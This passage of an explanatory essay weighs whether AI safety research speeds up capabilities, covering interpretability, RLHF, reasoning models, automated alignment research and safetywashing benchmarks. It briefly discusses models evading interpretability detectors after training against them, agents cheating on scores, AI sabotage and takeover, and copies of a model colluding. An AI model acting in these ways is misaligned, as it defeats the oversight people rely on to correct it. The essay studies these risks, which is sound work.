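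Adding a little attention closed most of the gap, 97.4% of it in one version. Together AI's *StripedHyena 7B* describes a commercial model of this kind, built by grafting together parts of transformers and Hyena.

*Mamba* (2023) instead let the current token determine how much of its summary the model keeps and how much it overwrites. Tri Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba could solve the induction test on sequences of up to about a million. A commenter on Chan's post thought this result was a bit misleading. A fixed-size summary can hold only a limited amount, so if a long enough random text appears twice, Mamba must fail to copy it, while a transformer can look back at the original.

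Mamba's successors reached commercial models. By the end of 2025, Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba had all released language models that combine a few attention layers with many recurrent layers, which need less computation. Hyena has been used in biology, where the Arc Institute built its Evo models of DNA on StripedHyena because genomes are extremely long. Researchers still use the test, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) applies a version of it to another new design. So interpretability contributed a little to a family of useful designs, whose main benefit is that they process long texts with less computation.

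### The record as people saw it in 2023

In forum discussions around the beginning of 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on capability externalities, said he could not name a state-of-the-art model that interpretability had made more accurate. He described the record as "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". When someone argued that good interpretability tools would obviously speed up capabilities research, he asked for one example of a substantial advance. Another commenter suggested Hyena, but cautioned that it had yet to perform as well as its paper claimed.

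Christiano thought the effect was "often far from zero", especially for work that really shows what models are doing inside. He didn't give an example either. He and Hendrycks disagreed partly about what to count. Hendrycks meant gains in general ability, while Christiano also included anything that makes AI products more valuable.

Christiano was nevertheless less worried than Hendrycks about externalities in general. He suggested judging research by its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the harm done by a unit of acceleration. Suppose one project yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and another yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second scores higher as long as *X* is below 9. He also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up the whole field by less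 than 1%.

Chan agreed at the time that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, he wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none had lasted as models grew. He had earlier offered the reassurance that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve leading models, but by the following March he thought this reassurance was substantially weaker.

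### Whether to publish

The good record might mainly show that interpretability was not yet good enough to matter. Nate Soares, then running MIRI, made this argument in 2023. He thought interpretability was some of the best safety work available, and that the field was probably not close to insights that would greatly improve AI. But if it ever succeeded well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected it to lead to serious capability improvements first, and researchers would need to start keeping results private in time. He wanted a network of researchers who shared their work freely with each other and promised not to use it to advance capabilities.

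Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), also expected usefulness for safety and for capabilities to rise together. They concluded that no single rule would suit all research, and that researchers should publish work with little capability potential widely but show riskier results to a few trusted people and organisations first. They warned against relying on a record of harmless publications, because a few decisions will account for most of the impact, and publishing five minor results without harm reveals very little about what a major one would do.

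Several people they consulted disagreed about where the danger begins. One, who gave his name as Lucius, thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected such knowledge to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because researchers had found current designs largely by guesswork and there was probably a lot of room for improvement.

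Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, was much more relaxed. He wanted a large field that included academics, and accepted that it was unrealistic to expect the field to do no harm at all. He thought that a researcher whose result would be harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. He cared more about whether the field admired people for understanding models or for raising the models' scores. He also told beginners to stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

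The researcher Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand make them worse at their tasks, so publishing those methods should do little to speed up AI. He also thought RLHF deserved the scrutiny more than interpretability did.

In the comments, one critic said that Anthropic's papers on the inner workings of transformers were excellent, but that publishing them had probably been harmful because they inspired work like Hyena. Someone else quoted an argument that secrecy does more harm than people realise. According to that argument, a small group can keep one brilliant insight to themselves, but secrecy would ruin progress that depends on thousands of people using and repairing shared software. The argument's author preferred a world where capabilities were six months further along after five years but anyone could look inside their models.

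That seems right about tools but less convincing about particular discoveries. A library for viewing a network's activity gets better when strangers use it. A finding that suggests a replacement for attention that needs less compute might be nearly as useful for safety if only a few hundred people had read it. A commenter on the case study of H3 advised researchers to study models' values, arguing that general exploration of how networks work will mostly turn up things that are easier to use for capabilities. Chan replied that it was unfair to judge exploratory work by whether it had already solved a particular problem.

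Anthropic, which published the research on induction heads, does not treat any area as automatically safe to publish. Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, has said that the company weighs each release separately and has a formal review for difficult cases.

### Training on what interpretability finds

H3's designers learned something from interpretability and then built an ordinary model. A developer can also use interpretability during training by rewarding or penalising a model for its internal activity. Nanda identified this in 2023 as something that could easily improve capabilities and alignment together. He thought it was important to try, partly to find out whether it would just break the interpretability methods and make the remaining failures subtler.

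Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain false claims, and a detector that reads the model's internal activity flags 90 of those 100. The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged, and afterwards the detector flags only 9 answers. This result fits two outcomes. The model may now give only about 10 false answers, if the detector still catches nine in ten. Or it may still give 100, if training changed the internal activity that goes with false claims so that the detector misses most of them.

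The developer can check by looking up the facts. It is harder to check for deception by a model that knows more than its overseers, which is what many safety researchers want the detectors to catch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz therefore called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. On this view, developers should use detectors only to check models and never train against them, because that training can make the checks less reliable.

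Goodfire, a company founded in 2024 to build products from interpretability, has taken the opposite side. In early 2026 it reported that using a detector of this kind to supply rewards had roughly halved how often a language model made things up, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A developer can reduce the risk by running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's answers, so that training can't alter the activity being measured. The new model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy doesn't recognise, but an independent detector not used in training would help to catch those.

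Anthropic researchers described a gentler method in August 2025. They found patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as flattery, and used them to identify training data likely to make a model flatter more. They also added the flattery pattern during fine-tuning. Because the pattern was already present, fine-tuning did less to instill it, and the model flattered less once they removed it. Its score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

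These measured gains are more in reliability and behaviour than in general ability. They barely count as externalities under Hendrycks's definition, but they clearly do under Christiano's, because a model that makes things up half as often is worth more to nearly every customer.

### Whether "almost no effect" still holds

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, thinks the old verdict was unfair to the field. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) lists cases in which interpretability improved models. In the oldest, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what the layers of an image-recognition network responded to and used it to find a state-of-the-art design. If that counts, Hendrycks's claim that no leading model had ever benefited from interpretability was wrong when he made it.

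Potts also lists H3 and several discoveries about attention. One is that attention heads often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, apparently because the weight has to go somewhere when nothing else is relevant. Researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere described these "attention sinks" in 2023, while trying to make language models handle very long conversations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, apply the finding by giving each head a built-in substitute for the sink.

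Few of these discoveries came from people working on safety. Zeiler and Fergus wanted better image recognition, and the researchers who described attention sinks wanted language models to handle longer conversations. Potts counts any careful analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal analysis by engineers. By that broad definition, interpretability has clearly made AI more capable, but most of that progress would have happened even if nobody had worried about AI safety.

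The view that safety-motivated interpretability research has had almost no effect on capabilities still seems roughly right for general ability. Its best-known contribution is to designs that process long texts more efficiently, and even there the researchers had another test to work with. The view looks out of date for reliability and control, where companies now use interpretability on purpose. Leading developers are now so secretive that an internal discovery that helped one of them might not become public for years.

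Making AI easier to trust also appears to have had little commercial effect so far. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that medical AI and other safety-critical fields make little use of interpretability findings because nobody there can certify that they are valid. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare.

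Potts is more critical of the safety record than of the capability record. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the network. Potts is optimistic about the long run but says he still can't point to a safety success story. He advises the field to seek more successes in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety".

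## Reasoning models and automated alignment research

Two later lines of work have the same origin as RLHF. In the first, researchers replaced some of the human judges with AI systems, and later with programs that check answers, which led to the reasoning models that companies sell today. In the second, they had AI agents do alignment research.

### AI feedback

Anthropic's first RLHF assistant often dodged sensitive questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by training an assistant without human labels for harm.

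The researchers wrote 16 short principles for criticising a model's replies. A model trained only to be helpful would recommend an app when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The researchers prompted this model to criticise its reply using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. They collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, most of them also written by a model, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewrites.

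The second stage was RLHF with AI judgments of harmlessness in place of human ones. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to a harmful prompt, and another language model picked the less harmful one according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

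Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant because the judges, unlike the people who had supplied the older labels, had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with the question. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and told people who had asked about racism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

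At first, AI feedback replaced human labour only in training models to avoid harm, and people still made all the comparisons about helpfulness. AI feedback had an obvious commercial use, since a developer could change the training goal by editing a list of principles instead of collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues gave the time this saved as one of their reasons for the work.

### Answers that a program can check

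A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but gave few details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pre-trained model and gave it no supervised fine-tuning. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each result with the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and rewarded correct answers. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but none for the content of that reasoning.

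The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for answer *i*, and *A_i* is its advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

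During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is above the average human competitor's score. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because it mixed English with Chinese and followed instructions badly. To make the finished model, R1, the team alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made it easier to read but slightly reduced performance. They added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage.

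| Test (scores in %) | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Preference over a rival's answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

### What reasoning models took from RLHF

R1-Zero learned mathematics without a reward model, the distinctive part of RLHF. Guo and colleagues left it out because models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs, as OpenAI's summarisers had. They used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, such rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust. Even then, the helpfulness comparisons came from an AI system, DeepSeek's own V3 model.

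The optimiser did reach reasoning models through RLHF. DeepSeek's algorithm is a simplified version of PPO, without the second large network that predicts rewards. RLHF is why people were using PPO on language models, but Schulman and colleagues had originally developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. The penalty for drifting from a starting model has a similar history. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used one on a network that composed melodies before OpenAI applied it to GPT-2. DeepSeek kept the penalty but weakened it, using a coefficient of 0.001 compared with InstructGPT's 0.02, and reset the starting point to the current model every 400 steps.

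The influence of infrastructure is harder to trace. A company that does RLHF on a large model needs special software and engineers who can keep the training stable. Once it has them, replacing the reward model with an answer checker is a fairly small change. DeepSeek had already trained V3 with reinforcement learning, and R1's preference training built on that work. Guo and colleagues also noticed that the web pages used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have indirectly learned a little from RLHF assistants.

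Researchers at Facebook and Google were already using automatic scores to reward text-writing networks in 2015 and 2016, when they tried the idea on translation, with modest gains. The biggest change after that was in the quality of pre-trained models. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers will include at least one right answer 93% of the time. If it gets the question right once in a thousand tries, the figure is under 2%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Scaling therefore probably contributed more to reasoning models than RLHF did.

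Alignment researchers had worked on a method more like this one. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Leike and Schulman trained a reward model on people's judgements of each step in mathematical solutions. They argued that this was good for alignment because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. DeepSeek rejected reward models of that kind too.

### A route missing from the 2023 estimates

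When Christiano and Habryka estimated by how many weeks RLHF had sped up AI, they were arguing about the money and competition that ChatGPT attracted. Neither counted the possibility that RLHF would make reinforcement learning on language models routine, and that somebody would then use it to teach reasoning. Christiano's later estimate of a few days also leaves this out, because it stops at 2020.

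The missing effect need not be small. Suppose AI progresses *k* times as fast once reasoning models exist, and RLHF made them arrive *m* months early. Then it brought AGI forward by

$$m\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

months. With *m* = 3 and *k* = 1.5 (both invented), that is one month, about the top of Christiano's range for the whole release of ChatGPT. If other people would have tried reinforcement learning on good language models just as soon, *m* is zero. The older work on translation suggests that they would have tried it eventually. Hassabis's surprise that RLHF worked suggests that a demonstration still saved some time. An extra few weeks seems plausible, which would matter a good deal to Christiano's estimate and less to Habryka's.

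### AI agents as alignment researchers

OpenAI made automated alignment research an official goal in July 2023. It set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024 when both leaders left. In its April 2025 safety plan, Google DeepMind expected AI to take on a growing role in safety, though the plan was not mainly about automating the research. Leike went to Anthropic, where Ngo suspects he is behind much of the recent work on automation. Anthropic says it does this work because safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

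Anthropic's first experiment, in the spring of 2026, used a problem that OpenAI's team had studied, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. If the teacher gets 60% on a test and the strong model could get 80%, then 70% is a score of 0.5. According to Anthropic, two of its researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production, so Claude may have found a method that worked mainly on the small models it had worked with.

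In a second, broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten faults: flattery, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests), obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deception, making things up, social bias, leaking private information, gaming a goal, and hiding uncertainty. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing fixes and testing them on a small open model.

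An agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, so going from 60% to 80% scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

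On all ten faults, the top-ranked fix also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Fixes chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did well in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and grades the response. However, the faults remained in part. In two runs on flattery with the full set-up, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

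Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

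### The effect on general ability

Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With the winning fixes, knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten faults, and mathematics scores did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The check did not flag these losses because each test was small, and a fall counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one fall could be chance, but all ten results fell, and ten coin tosses come up all tails only once in 1,024 tries. The tests shared questions and some of the models, so the real odds are less extreme, but the fixes very probably made the models a bit worse at following instructions. This alignment research has very little capability externality, and the likely loss is in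 a skill that customers care about.

Another trial was closer to how a company might use the agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their fixes would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers now use to make models better at reasoning.

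A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

### Whether alignment research is a separate skill

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that training a model to do good alignment research in effect also trains it to do good capabilities research. He finds it easy to imagine that people trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier would have invented reasoning models, especially if they had wanted better conceptual reasoning. That seems right, since an alignment team would have wanted an assistant that checks its own work and backs out of dead ends, as R1-Zero turned out to do.

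He also suspects that the next big limit on capabilities will be grading work that no program can check. Guo and colleagues ran into this limit with tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable reward and so could not run their method for long. If scalable oversight produced a trustworthy grader for long reports, developers could apply R1's training method to a large share of office work.

A commenter who appears to be Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the case for improving models' conceptual research "a very tenuous story of impact" and wished people would stop. Ngo's claim that such work would speed up capabilities goes further.

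Marks defends a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. Each model must not take over, and it must be useful enough to help ensure that its successor meets both conditions. To be that useful, it must be good at the work and not sabotage it. Marks argues that if this plan has any chance of working, small improvements matter a lot, such as making the next model slightly less inclined to sabotage safety research.

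Ngo replied that nobody has a solid signal of how close a model is to taking over, so a company can keep believing the plan is working until it fails. He would rather ask whether AI systems are gaining more power for themselves than people gain from deploying them. He also worries that copies of Claude, which share a strong persona, will cooperate more reliably than other models do, so that their failures happen together and are harder to notice. Another commenter thought Anthropic's automated researchers, which do fairly simple tasks, were not the same thing as Marks's sequence. The trial with Sonnet and Opus is a small example of one step in that sequence, but its success was judged by an automated audit.

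Distinguishing between using a model and training one resolves part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used a finished model and did not make any model better at research. Their fixes were clearly different from capabilities work, but they required the same skills. The agents read papers, wrote training code and tried to improve their scores on a leaderboard. The same set-up would do capabilities research if the agents were given mathematics tests instead of deception tests.

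To test whether the skills can be separated, someone could train one copy of a model on alignment research and another on ordinary machine learning research, then test each copy in both fields. Suppose each copy starts at 40 out of 100 on both tests. If the first copy rises to 60 in alignment and 43 in capabilities, the skills are largely separate. If it rises to 60 and 58, Ngo is right. The alignment test would have to include work that is hard to score, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, because both fields involve improving benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues did not run this experiment.

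R1's results offer some indirect evidence. The last stage of training raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points and its mathematics score by less than two, so developers can improve some skills without much effect on others. This may favour capabilities, because developers can easily train on whatever a program can check. That includes much of the engineering that makes models stronger, while the hardest alignment questions depend on judgement. Marks accepts that AI gives a much smaller speedup to work that depends on judgement, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for a similar reason.

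Suppose a capabilities project and an alignment project would each take people a year, and agents do research ten times as fast as people. If agents can do all of the capabilities project, it takes 1.2 months. If half of the alignment project requires judgement that only people can supply, it takes 6.6 months, of which 6 are human work and 0.6 is agent work. Both fields speed up, but capabilities research now moves 5.5 times as fast as alignment research, and assigning more agents to alignment would not shorten the six months of human work.

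## Testing whether safety work is really capabilities work

Arguments about whether a project is really safety research tend to be about the researchers' motives or what the work might lead to. Hendrycks helped devise two tests that could replace some of that argument with evidence. One is a questionnaire researchers fill in about their own papers, and the other compares models' scores on safety tests with their scores on general ability tests.

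### A questionnaire for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika call their questionnaire an x-risk (existential risk) sheet. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. For two of these, researchers write out how their work improves safety more than general capabilities and how it might still speed up AI. The other four have boxes to tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not fill in a sheet for RLHF, but the answers for RLHF on language models are fairly easy to guess.

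| Question | Authors tick the box if | RLHF on language models |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks | The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study | Yes, such as summarising and answering questions |
| General goals | The work helps with anything on a long list, including reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and following clear instructions | Yes, since helpfulness and following instructions were the aim |
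| Correlation with general aptitude | Intelligence or education strongly predicts how well people do the task | Probably, since educated people tend to write better summaries |
| Safety via capabilities | Safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | Probably, since labellers reward both at once |

This fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's doubts about training models on people's preferences. They would rather researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. But they warn that no single answer is decisive, so four ticks would count against RLHF without settling the question.

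The list of general goals would catch most of the other disputed work too. It includes giving models access to the internet, which covers WebGPT, and scalability, which covers the scaling laws. It would probably have missed the paper on induction heads, which explained how existing networks work and did not set out to improve them. An honest checklist for that paper could have had every box empty, and the designers of H3 would still have read it.

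### How researchers have answered

The most candid sheet comes from *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), an RLHF paper on what happens when the people giving feedback know about different things. The paper simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise. When the program sent each comparison to the teacher who knew most about it, instead of to one at random, its average score on a simulated walking task rose from 259 to 890.

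In their sheet, Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote that reward models had already brought remarkable gains in language generation. They added that these gains, often described as lowering the alignment tax, "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI and x-risk". They still expected the work to do more good than harm, because companies can easily train AI to maximise clicks or profit, and RLHF might help harder-to-measure tasks, such as alignment research, keep up.

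They answered no to the question about general aptitude. That seems right for a simulated walker but wrong for a chatbot that summarises documents, even though the same method could train both. The answer depends on which skill they think their paper is about.

Other papers acknowledged less effect on capabilities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, for example whether its probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to one. Its sheet leaves all four capability boxes empty and states, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." However, an earlier appendix tries prompts meant to make models more consistent, which is at least a small capabilities idea. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and adjusting a model's internal activity, argues that its methods only nudge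 a fixed model and so bring no broad gain in ability. It acknowledges a different danger, that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder. *HarmBench* (2024), a set of tests for attacks on models, says that tools for finding such attacks could conceivably improve general capabilities, but judges that the safety benefit outweighs this.

These authors all concluded that their work was good on balance, which is unsurprising because they had chosen to do it. The form also leaves room for the usual excuses. One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own sample sheets covers a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. In it, they admit that the team made a popular software library generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, which helps capabilities research. They left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups, which is the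 replaceability argument again, though it is probably correct here.

### Measuring the overlap

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger team tried to measure the overlap instead of asking authors about it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. The team wanted to know which safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) make this easy.

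They collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only had pre-training, and 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's position along that combination is its capability score:

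$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and *PC₁* is the list of weights. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the rest.

Finally, they compared the models' ranking on the capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

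Suppose there are four models and only two capability tests (all these scores are invented).

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.73 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.45 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0.17 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 2.00 | 70 | 60 |

With two positively correlated tests, the weights are equal, at 1/√2 each. Model A is 1.26 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.18 below in mathematics, so its capability score is −(1.26 + 1.18)/√2 = −1.73. For rankings without ties, the correlation is

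$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. On jailbreaks they add up to 14, and the correlation is −0.4. Ren and colleagues would call this truthfulness test a likely vehicle for safetywashing, and the jailbreak test a measure of something else.

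### What they found

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The table gives the results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

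| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench (conversations graded by a language model) | 0.79 |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Root mean square calibration error | 0.20 |
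| Older adversarial tests | ANLI (questions chosen because they fooled earlier models) | 0.82 |
| Older adversarial tests | AdvGLUE (questions with typos and rewording) | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts written by another language model | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks | Suffixes found by an optimisation algorithm | −0.28 |

More capable chat models were also more likely to repeat a user's opinion back (the correlation between capability and safety score was −0.67), and they knew more that would help someone make weapons (−0.81 to −0.88). So Ren and colleagues don't think capability makes models safer overall.

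The two calibration results show how much the choice of formula can matter. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time, while another's is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. A company that measures calibration with the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" when its model has only become more accurate.

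### What a correlation leaves out

None of this shows that research on a correlated benchmark speeds up AI. Suppose a safety team raises model D's truthfulness from 70 to 90 without changing its knowledge or mathematics scores. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition, that is a safety gain with no externality. But D was already first on truthfulness, so the ranks don't change and the correlation is still 0.8.

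The human preference figures are even weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem, because Ren and colleagues compared chat models with other chat models, all of which had already had some fine-tuning to make them helpful. They found that people prefer more capable assistants. To learn what RLHF adds, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022. InstructGPT lost points on several standard benchmarks, so it looks more like safety work by that test than it does on the questionnaire.

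Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that researchers could hold the model fixed when they test a safety method, but they think researchers stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for example, reported gains on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that part only to check ordinary question answering. This argument is persuasive as a warning about companies' announcements but weaker as a judgement on research, because a careful team can still follow the norm.

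Their treatment of scalable oversight has a similar weakness. They found correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 for two sets of hard questions used in oversight experiments, and concluded that much of this research was repackaged capabilities work. But an oversight experiment is meant to show how much better a person judges answers with help than without it, which a model's own score on the questions doesn't measure.

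Useful safety work can also correlate with capability. Suppose four models, from least to most capable, give dangerous medical advice in 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of conversations. Safety and capability have a perfect rank correlation, but the best model still gives dangerous advice in one conversation in twenty. Ren and colleagues would tell safety researchers to leave such problems to the next generation of models and work on ones that greater capability won't solve. That is reasonable if the next generation comes before many people get hurt.

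Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. It also can't rule out that resistance to jailbreaks speeds up AI by making companies more willing to release a model.

### Newer data

Desai, Truong and colleagues have since repeated parts of the analysis with more recent models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after checking them. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests with the same label, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

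One question from BBQ, for example, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish.

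They also found that how benchmarks collect and grade answers was a better predictor of which ones agreed than what they were supposed to measure, which is a problem for the whole method. Most of the 12 capability tests in *Safetywashing* are multiple choice, as is the version of TruthfulQA it used, while jailbreak tests need a person or a program to grade free text. Some of the gap between truthfulness and jailbreak tests in their correlation with capability may therefore come from the format. The format can't explain the whole gap, because MT-Bench also grades free text and its correlation with capability was 0.79.

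Small samples can also mislead. With four models, two unrelated tests will have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. The choice of metric mattered as much. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether models can tell from a record of an agent's actions if the agent did something unsafe. Its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a broad knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have had a higher headline score than five of the 21 models.

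Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. Their data can't show why, but the result is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety separately from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. It measured capability with LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classified as an alignment measure. Neither team treated the ranking as a safety test.

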